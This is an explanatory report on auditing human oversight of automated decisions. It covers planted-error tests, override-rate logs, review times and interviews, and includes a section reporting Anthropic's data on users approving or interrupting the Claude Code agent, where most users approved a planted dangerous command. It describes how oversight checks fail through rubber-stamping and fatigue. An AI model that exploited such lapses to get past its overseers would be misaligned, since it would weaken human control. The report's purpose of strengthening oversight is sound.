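A planted error is a known mistake inserted into an overseer's normal work to see whether she catches it. In a simulation, an overseer knows it's a test, but when a few test cases arrive among hundreds of real ones, she can't tell which are which and has to treat each as if it might be real. Airports have used this method on baggage screeners for about 25 years, long enough for researchers to learn how informative the scores are.

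### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

Screeners examine X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives. Real threats are so rare that a supervisor could watch a screener for years without learning whether he would notice one. Threat image projection tests this by adding a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced it, officials hoped that fake threats throughout the shift would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

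A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictitious. If it was, he examines the bag again without it, in case the passenger has packed a real one. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The system also alerts him when he misses a fictitious item.

The EU's aviation security regulation (EUR-Lex, 2023, version of 1 January 2023) requires each X-ray screener's performance to be evaluated every six months. Screeners receive their results, and their further training must address any weaknesses. An airport can count the planted images as on-the-job training only if its library holds at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles. With a small library, screeners could learn to recognise the test images instead of the threats.

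At many airports, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

### How well the scores reflect ability

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The airport added them to 2.9% of bags. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener may score well just by getting easy ones. The researchers therefore estimated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability. At a reliability of 0.7, random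 error accounts for the other 30%.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. The number of planted images needed per screener roughly doubled during the study.

| Reliability | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
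| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The number rose because scores rose. Once most screeners caught over 90% of the images, the scores no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or may have seen the same images too often, and the data can't show which.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items on average. Those who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so planted images do measure some real detection skill. But average scores were higher on planted images than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

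One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport and judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

These flaws may not matter much. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same images to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to spot, but threats in unlikely places were not clearly easier. Correcting the odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

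### Forced errors in AI systems

AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error mode", which is a version of this method for AI. The agency illustrates it with two invented cases. In one, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the other, software proposes an amount of public aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and an official has to correct it. Requiring the right answer makes the test stricter, because a doctor can't pass by rejecting every proposal.

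Airports plant fictitious threats in live screening, but AESIA would restrict forced errors to test environments with realistic data, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. The deployer would use these forced errors before launch and later for training. The restriction is clearly right for the insulin pump, because a doctor who misses a planted wrong dose in live use could harm a patient, while a screener who misses a fictitious bomb creates no new danger. The drawback of a separate test environment is that the doctors know they are being tested.

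A third option for a firm that uses dismissal software is to put invented employees into the live queue and block any decision about them from taking effect. This departs from the agency's advice, which isn't binding. Before trying it, the firm should show that an approved dummy case can't produce a letter or a payroll change.

Using invented employees also lets the warehouse firm measure false alarms. It can plant correct recommendations alongside the wrong ones and count how many of each its reviewers reject. By contrast, the airport system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded how many fictitious threats each screener caught, but couldn't separate false alarms from bags rightly stopped for other items, such as a large bottle of water. Researchers therefore couldn't calculate a screener's sensitivity or response bias.

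### The warehouse firm's results

Suppose the firm plants 30 wrong recommendations and its four reviewers catch 24, or 80%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (30) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 63% to 90%. If 50 of the software's recommendations are wrong each month, the reviewers may be missing between 5 and 19 of them.

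The firm's criterion was a catch rate of at least 90%, and the reviewers caught 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. A team with a true catch rate of 90% would catch 24 or fewer about 7% of the time, so the result doesn't quite prove that the reviewers fall short. But the firm has to show that they meet the standard, and it hasn't. An auditor should record the criterion as not met and report the whole interval, because "80%" alone suggests much more precision than the test provides.

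A stricter firm might want to show that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors. For 95% confidence, it needs 59 planted errors with none missed. If reviewers missed exactly 5%, their chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8%. With 58 errors, the chance would be 5.1%, just over the 5% limit. If reviewers miss one, the firm needs 93 planted errors in total.

Good reviewers can easily fail this test. A team that misses only 2% of errors is comfortably within the standard but has a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. The firm will be tempted to keep planting errors until it gets a run of 59, but a run obtained that way would prove very little. The dated document that records the firm's threshold should therefore also fix the number of planted errors and the number of misses allowed.

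Fifty-nine errors divided among four reviewers is about 15 each, far too few to compare them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

In this formula, r₁ is the known reliability, k is the new length divided by the old one, and r₂ is the new reliability. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted their data well. If 100 planted errors give a reliability of 0.7, then 15 give only about 0.26, assuming the firm's reviewers and planted errors vary about as much as the airport's screeners and images. Roughly three quarters of the differences between the reviewers' scores would then be due to chance. The firm could judge its oversight arrangement by the reviewers' combined result, but it would have no fair basis for disciplining the reviewer who scored lowest. Reaching even 0.7 would take 400 planted errors,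 or 100 hours of careful reviewing.

### People find more errors when errors are common

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this prevalence effect in 2005, and later research found it among trained radiologists and airport screeners too. Planting errors makes them more common, so any test that uses planted errors can overstate the share people catch in their normal work.

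If the warehouse firm plants all 59 errors in one month, the share of wrong recommendations rises from 5% to about 10%. Reviewers who keep finding mistakes are likely to look harder, so the test would measure them when they are more careful than usual. The distortion is greater when the software is more accurate. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same test would raise the share to 6.5%. If the firm spread the planted errors over six months, it would add about ten a month, and the share in the original example would stay just under 6%.

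Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this effect could be useful. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 extra displays and told students after each one whether it had contained a T. For about half of the students, every extra display contained a T, and for the rest, half of the extra displays did. The students then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. A permanent programme of planted errors might therefore improve oversight as well as measure it. But if a firm plants errors only during the audit, the improvement may disappear afterwards.

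The improvement was also narrow. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When every extra target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, which may explain the narrow improvement.

Reading a personnel file is very different from searching for letters, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But if the firm plants only protected-leave errors, its reviewers may become excellent at checking leave and still overlook timecards that belong to someone else with the same name. The planted errors should cover every way the software is known to fail, roughly in proportion to how often each failure occurs, and include some kinds of error that nobody has seen yet.

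Planted cases also need to look real. Reviewers would soon spot an invented employee whose file shows no holidays or previous address and was created at three in the morning. Copying a closed case and changing the identifying details is probably better than writing one from scratch. The firm can then ask experienced reviewers who won't take part in the test to rate how realistic the planted cases look, much as Riz à Porta and colleagues did.

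### Protecting employees and reviewers

A planted error must never concern a real employee. If the firm falsified a warehouse worker's attendance record and the reviewer approved the dismissal, the worker might receive the letter before anyone intervened. Even if the firm stopped the letter, his supervisor might already have heard that he was leaving.

Invented employees remove most of this danger but need some precautions:

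- The block on letters and payroll changes sits outside the reviewer's screen, so the case looks normal to her.
- Someone outside the review team keeps the list of planted cases and compares it every day with the letters sent and the payroll changes made.
- The firm leaves planted cases out of its statistics and out of any data that the vendor uses to retrain the software. Otherwise a missed error could teach the model that dismissing people on leave is correct.
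- The firm adds working time for the extra cases. Fifty-nine take about 15 hours, and without extra time the real employees in the queue would get less attention.

If a planted case involves a fictional employee, a careful reviewer may also call that employee's supervisor. Someone has to be ready to take the call. Otherwise, the most conscientious reviewers will be the ones who discover the test or waste time on it.

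Reviewers have their own interests in how they are tested. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that planted images were used to monitor their performance, and their scores were still informative. The firm can therefore tell reviewers that it plants errors, how many to expect in a year and how it will use the results, and keep secret only which cases contain them. An individual reviewer can hardly refuse her employer's request, so an agreement with a union or works council is better evidence of consent than a signed form.

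Each reviewer should see her own results and be able to argue that a planted "error" was a reasonable decision. If several reviewers miss the same one, the case may be flawed, the screen may be confusing, or eight minutes may be too little time to read the case. Paying a bonus for each planted error caught would be a mistake, because a reviewer could earn it by rejecting almost everything.

Feedback can also do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who reports a suspicious bag, and learns that the item wasn't planted, may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a recommendation and isn't told it was a test might conclude that she was wrong. The firm should make clear to her that the lack of a message is not evidence either way, and have her explain in writing if she later changes her mind.

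### Checking skills again

A reviewer who passes one test may no longer be good at the job two years later. Airline pilots must pass proficiency checks throughout their careers, usually in a simulator. EU rules require X-ray screeners to recertify at least every three years, with both a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance on the job. A screener who doesn't complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally three months, loses the right to do the work. Some other airport security staff who haven't used a skill for more than six months must retrain before they return to security duties.

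The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but sets no interval for checking that they still are. This gap could matter because working with AI may weaken the skills overseers need to correct it.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, by Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, sets out its results. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate of 19 experienced doctors in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, counting only examinations the doctors did without AI. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancerous.

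The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

But the researchers did not assign examinations to AI at random, so other changes could have caused the fall. For example, if doctors began to use AI mainly on patients who were likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths. The review also mentions seasonal variation and general trends over time, and it found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary, also advises caution, though it accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

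Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have lost attention or motivation, which would probably be easier to restore. A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), included doctors with different levels of experience. A beginner might learn from the highlighting while an expert becomes less watchful, so an average of the two could show no change.

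For dismissal software, the corresponding check is to give reviewers invented cases without a recommendation and see whether they still find the protected leave. Reviewers need this skill every time they disagree with the software, and would need it if someone halted the software. A small firm can detect only a large decline. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 wrong cases in each round, or more than 70 hours of reviewing. Twenty cases per reviewer every six months would be feasible and enough to detect a collapse. A vendor with two hundred customers could pool their results to look for a slower decline.

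## Operating records: override rates, review times and workload

Planted errors take time to write and review, but most review software records ordinary decisions automatically, so an auditor can study thousands of real cases, including some from before anyone knew about the audit. The easiest figure to extract is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that overseers change or reject. It is a mistake to treat a low rate as proof of good software or a high one as proof of vigorous oversight, as an employer may do.

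### What a log should contain

An oversight audit needs six things for every case, whether the reviewer approved the recommendation or rejected it.

| What to record | Example from the dismissal software |
|---|---|
| The output | "Dismiss: chronic absence", software version 4.2 |
| What the overseer saw | Recommendation and timecards; leave record not opened |
| Time spent | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
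| The decision | Approved |
| The reason | "Timecards confirm 12 absences" |
| The later outcome | Employee appealed; firm reinstated her after 19 days |

With only the output and the decision, an auditor can calculate an override rate but can't explain it.

Auditors find it hardest to reconstruct what the reviewer saw, because records change. If a reviewer approves an employee's dismissal on Thursday and someone enters the employee's leave on Friday, the reviewer will look careless to an auditor who opens the file a month later. The log should therefore identify the version of each record that the reviewer saw.

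Review times also need careful interpretation. Software usually measures how long a case stayed open, so a case left open over lunch may appear to have had a 40-minute review. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can compare 12 absences with a leave record in four seconds. If the software lets a reviewer approve 30 cases with one click, the log should record that.

The later outcome is usually recorded in another system, such as payroll or the appeals file, so the systems need a shared case number. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone contested.

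### Two draft standards on logging

Two standards on logging are in preparation. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is part 1 of a series that also includes the draft on human oversight, as part 3. According to iTeh Standards, part 1 entered the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment, on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for the end of May 2027. Part 1 covers AI systems in every sector and mainly addresses their suppliers.

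The draft requires a system to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor its operation at the deployer. It defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. A log could meet that definition if it recorded that the dismissal software ran as designed but not whether the reviewer opened the leave record. The table of contents has a heading for the people involved in review, but only under remote biometric identification.

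The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which could cover a record that nobody opened. If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the log to last until someone can identify and attribute that harm. For a dismissal, this could well take longer than the six months for which the AI Act generally requires deployers to keep logs.

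The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, was out for ballot from November 2025 to February 2026, and iTeh Standards lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. The draft names human oversight as one of three triggers for logging, alongside the system's operation and automated monitoring, and gives "user override" as an example of an event. A typical log entry has a time, source, event type, content and severity level.

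The organisation selects which events to log according to risk. An auditor should insist on logs of both overrides and routine approvals, because every error that a reviewer misses is among the approvals, even though a vendor might reasonably consider them unimportant.

### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they reject. The last two are the hit rate and false-alarm rate from signal detection theory. Overseers override h of the wrong outputs and f of the correct ones, so

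override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The log contains only the left side of this equation, and very different combinations of values on the right side produce the same number. In each row below, reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations and override 10.

| | Wrong | Wrong and caught | Wrong and missed | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1%, h = 100%, f = 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| e = 10%, h = 10%, f = 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
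| e = 5%, h = 0, f = 1.05% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The override rate is 1% in all three rows. In the top row, the software is accurate and the reviewers make no mistakes. In the middle row, the software makes ten times as many errors and the reviewers miss nine in ten of them. In the bottom row, the reviewers reject only correct recommendations.

An auditor who also knows the error rate, e, can set an upper limit on h, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they override, so h is at most the override rate divided by e. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. This limit can show that oversight is poor but not that it is good, because reviewers who override 5% might have caught all the errors or none.

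### Rechecking a random sample

Independent re-review can distinguish the top row of the table from the middle row. A second reviewer with complete records judges a random sample of approved cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. In the top row, the second reviewer would find no wrong approvals. In the middle row, 90 of the 990 approvals are wrong, so a sample of 100 should contain about nine. The chance that it contains none is below 1 in 10,000. At 15 minutes a case, re-reviewing 100 cases takes 25 hours.

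To estimate h and f, the auditor samples overrides as well as approvals. Suppose the warehouse firm's reviewers override 60 of 1,000 recommendations. The second reviewer checks all 60 overrides and finds that 40 were justified. She also checks 188 of the 940 approvals, one in five, and finds two wrong, which suggests about ten among all 940. The software therefore made about 50 errors (e = 5%), the reviewers caught 40 of them (h = 80%), and they rejected 20 of 950 correct recommendations (f = 2.1%).

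These estimates are less precise than they look because the number of missed errors is estimated from only two cases. A 95% Wilson interval puts the wrong approvals between about 3 and 36, so the true catch rate could be between 53% and 93%. The recheck takes 62 hours. When real errors are this rare, estimating h with planted errors takes less time, but planted errors don't measure how often the software is wrong.

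As with user trials, rechecking works best for questions that can be answered from records. A disagreement between two reviewers on a matter of judgement doesn't show that either made an error.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 data points such as age, disability and interview answers. The profile determined what help someone could apply for. Clerks could refuse the result, but early figures show they changed only 0.58% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the rate as "just under 1 in 100".

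By the limit above, if even 5% of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12% of those. The true error rate is unknown, but Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found unreliable data, a misapplied psychometric model and a formula that its designers had fitted to their prior assumptions. With these faults, it seems unlikely that more than 99% of the profiles were right. In a government evaluation, 44% of the clerks' offices called profiling useless in their daily work.

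AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks rarely overrode the software, mainly because they lacked time, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the software also recorded each change and required the clerk to type a justification. Sterz and colleagues warn of the same disincentive.

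The log also did not capture all of the clerks' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. Clerks had to match each person's main obstacle to work with one of 22 options, so a clerk could presumably change the profile by choosing a different option. The log would then record the software's result as accepted. An auditor should therefore look for edits to the input shortly before a decision, as well as overrides.

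Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. After the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the system's legal basis was inadequate, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

### Cigna's review times

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The insurer's software had flagged the requests because the treatment didn't match the diagnoses Cigna covered. At that speed, 300,000 cases take 100 hours to review, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

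Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and matches codes without using AI, and that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. This reply doesn't explain how a doctor could examine a case in 1.2 seconds. The points are relevant to how much harm a hasty rejection does, though a patient may still have to pay the bill.

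Short review times are unusually strong evidence because an auditor can use them to rule out a meaningful review without rechecking the cases, although a long review time doesn't show that the review was careful. The auditor can set a minimum by timing how long it takes just to open and read the necessary records, then count the decisions made in less time. The share of decisions below the minimum is more useful than the average review time, because one case left open overnight can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of rushed decisions.

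### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. A 2006 review by Van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Rates this high often mean that the alerts are poor. A doctor who gets the same warning about a harmless combination ten times a day will dismiss it, and may then dismiss a warning that matters.

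Someone has to examine the overrides to distinguish bad alerts from careless doctors. Nanji and colleagues did this in 2014 for outpatient prescriptions in the United States. Doctors overrode about 78% of kidney-function alerts and 77% of allergy alerts. But when the researchers judged a sample of the overrides, they found that 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney-function overrides.

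A hospital that looked only at override rates might have treated both alerts alike. The allergy alerts needed better rules for when to appear, while the kidney alerts were often right and doctors ignored them. A warehouse firm should likewise break down its override rate by type of recommendation before deciding whether to retrain its reviewers or complain to the vendor.

### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

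Some of the largest recent records of human oversight come from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code. Its developer, Anthropic, measured how users supervise it and published the figures. The company had a commercial interest in the results.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

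Anthropic plausibly interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each action to watching and intervening. But an interruption isn't always a correction. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow or excessive in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the reasons, and its staff couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy constraints.

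Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Like any override rate, the 3% rejection rate for permissions is ambiguous, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate also excludes requests that users never see, and 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

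To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used this comparison to justify replacing manual approval with the check as the default.

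The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than with their own files, so real users might do better. Low stakes can't easily explain the decline, though, because they stayed the same throughout a session. Anthropic's comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that the testers and the automated check refused. Without it, we know that the check blocked more, but not whether it was better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones.

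People seem to engage more with one substantial decision, such as whether to approve a plan, than with a hundred small ones, although a user may reject a plan simply because she wants something else. An employer whose AI agent updates personnel records might get better oversight from a daily list of proposed changes than from a pop-up for each one.

### Code review when output triples

Programmers usually submit each change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company and analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI.

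By the end, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workload per reviewer | 1 | 2 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. This suggests that people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and handle extra work by approving it without comment. The company measured success by the number of accepted pull requests, which did not show this change in review.

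Developers did not undo a larger share of changes after the loss of human review than before it. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others and attracted slightly more comments, so reviewers were not simply approving AI's work without checking it.

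A single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools is not typical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, both before and after coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

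### A capacity check for the warehouse firm

An auditor can often detect an overload like this with a roster and a calculator. The time available for each case is

reviewers × minutes a day × working days ÷ cases

The warehouse firm's four reviewers had just under eight minutes per recommendation when each spent one day a week on reviews. If the firm instead gave each of them two hours every working day, they would have 4 × 120 × 21 = 10,080 minutes over 21 working days, or about 10 minutes for each of the 1,000 recommendations.

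A careful review takes 15 minutes, so the firm still fails its time criterion. It meets its workload limit, since each reviewer now handles about 12 cases a day and the maximum is 20. To allow 15 minutes per case, the firm would have to give each reviewer almost three hours a day for reviews or cut the recommendations to 672 a month.

Ten minutes is also the best case, possible only if nobody is ill, planted errors and rechecks take no time, and cases arrive evenly. The recheck of 248 cases described above would take 62 of the month's 168 hours. If 200 recommendations arrive on the last day of the month and the firm wants them cleared before payroll runs, reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for the busiest day.

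Comparing the time available per case with the logged review times can show where the problem lies. If reviewers have 10 minutes a case and typically use nine, they probably need more time. If they use two, adding hours is unlikely to help, and the auditor should look at incentives, the design of the review screen or boredom. If the logged hours exceed the rostered hours, people may be reviewing cases in the evening, or the software may be recording lunch breaks as review time.

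An employer can use the check to prove that a careful review was impossible, but not that one took place. The employer can also run the check before buying software, using the vendor's estimate of how many recommendations it will produce.

### Quotas and other distortions

A firm worried about rubber-stamping might require its reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers override only ten, all of them wrong, for an override rate of 1%. They could meet the quota by rejecting another 40 at random. On average, this would catch one or two more errors and overturn about 38 correct recommendations. The override rate would then match the software's error rate, so the firm's oversight would look perfect even though the reviewers had missed most of the errors.

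A maximum override rate discourages reviewers from overriding the system, even if the limit is only a supervisor's disapproval of anyone who disagrees too often. A minimum review time is no safer, because a reviewer can meet it by opening a case and doing something else.

People don't always game targets. The software company's developers could have doubled their count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, but He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Human review, for which the company had set no target, deteriorated. The researchers recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Coverage seems a reasonable target if someone rechecks a sample, but reviewers can easily fake depth if any comment counts.

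The firm can avoid most of these problems by using the override rate to decide where to investigate and keeping it out of appraisals and bonuses. A change in the rate is often more informative than its level. If the rate falls from 6% to 2% in the week after a software update, the new version may be better, or its explanations may just be more persuasive. Rechecking that week's approvals would help the firm tell which.

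### The privacy of reviewers

A log detailed enough for an audit also records when each reviewer worked, which files they opened and how long they took. The GDPR applies to this data because it concerns identifiable employees. A manager could use it to rank reviewers by speed, which would break the firm's own rule against rewarding speed or agreement. If the firm used AI to evaluate reviewers from their logs, that system could itself be high-risk under the AI Act.

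Logging can also change the decisions it records, as it probably did in Poland. The firm's rule requiring equal written reasons should reduce this effect, and so should an agreement with workers' representatives on who may see the log and for what purpose. Auditors need to know which records a reviewer opened and when she decided, but they don't need her keystrokes, webcam images or time away from her desk.

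The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would require organisations to identify the privacy requirements for their logs, and describes how to remove identifying details. Replacing names with codes is a sensible start, and someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should keep the key. But in a team of four, anyone with the roster can work out who reviewed cases on a particular evening. The firm could give managers only monthly totals for the whole team and let the auditor alone see individual entries.

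Removing too much detail would make the log useless for an audit. If the firm deleted the case numbers, the auditor couldn't match decisions with payroll or recheck a sample, and would have to accept the firm's totals on trust.

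## Testimony, inspections and case findings

To find out whether a reviewer dares to override the software, an auditor has to ask her, watch her work, or look at what happened to people who overrode it before. This is true even if her role description gives her full authority and the reject button passes every test. A log may show that she opened the leave record and approved a dismissal anyway, but not whether she thought the dismissal was right or approved it because her director had complained about her last refusal.

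In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a Wall Street Journal article, Bannon (2023) describes the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. Beebe received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She thought the alert was wrong because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood values that triggered it. Nurses could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but Beebe said they risked discipline if they were wrong. She took the blood sample that the protocol required, and the patient didn't have sepsis. Beebe also represented her union at the hospital, so an auditor who heard her account would want to read the disciplinary rules and speak to nurses without a union role.

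### Interviews and observation

Asking "Do you feel free to override the software?" invites a yes from anyone who suspects that the answer will reach her manager. Questions about particular events are harder to answer with a formula:

- When did you last think that a recommendation was wrong?
- What did you do about it, and whom did you tell?
- What happened to the employee afterwards, and what happened to you?
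- What would your manager do if you rejected ten recommendations tomorrow?

The auditor can check some interview answers against records. If a reviewer remembers refusing a dismissal in March, the log and the payroll file should both show it. If she says a colleague lost the day shift after refusing three dismissals in a week, the roster will show whether the shift changed, but not why.

Confidentiality is hard to protect in a team of four, because a manager who reads that "one reviewer fears reprisals" will soon guess which one. The auditor should interview all four, away from the office, so that nobody stands out for having talked. Former reviewers have less to lose and may speak more freely, although someone who left on bad terms may exaggerate. Before each interview, the auditor also has to explain what she can't keep secret, such as evidence a court orders her to hand over.

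The auditor should hold a separate set of interviews with dismissed employees, drawing their names at random from payroll. The appeals file lists only people who knew they could appeal, and if the employer chooses whom she interviews, she will probably meet the satisfied ones.

By watching people work, an auditor can notice habits they don't mention because they seem normal. An auditor who sits beside a reviewer for a morning might see her call the regional director before every rejection but never before an approval. The log would record only a longer review time. People behave differently when watched, so the auditor should compare that morning's review times with those from the same morning a week earlier. If the reviewer normally takes two minutes a case but took ten during the visit, the auditor has seen how she thinks she should work.

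### Surveys of overseers and workers

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but their results depend heavily on who runs them and who responds. National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses in 2023. Bannon reports that 24% said a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices that they believed, based on their clinical judgement and scope of practice, were not in patients' best interest. Of these nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the decision, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it.

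The last three percentages describe only about 250 people, so roughly 43 nurses said they could override the algorithm on their own. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. The survey is still useful because its follow-up question separates overrides nurses can make on their own from those that need permission. Most policies on human oversight don't make that distinction.

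The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu report that 28% were concerned that accountability is unclear when the software makes a wrong decision, and 27% that they couldn't easily follow its logic. These managers resemble the personnel manager in the warehouse more than the nurses do. But their concerns don't show how they acted when they disagreed with the software, and a manager who never disagreed with it might have no concerns.

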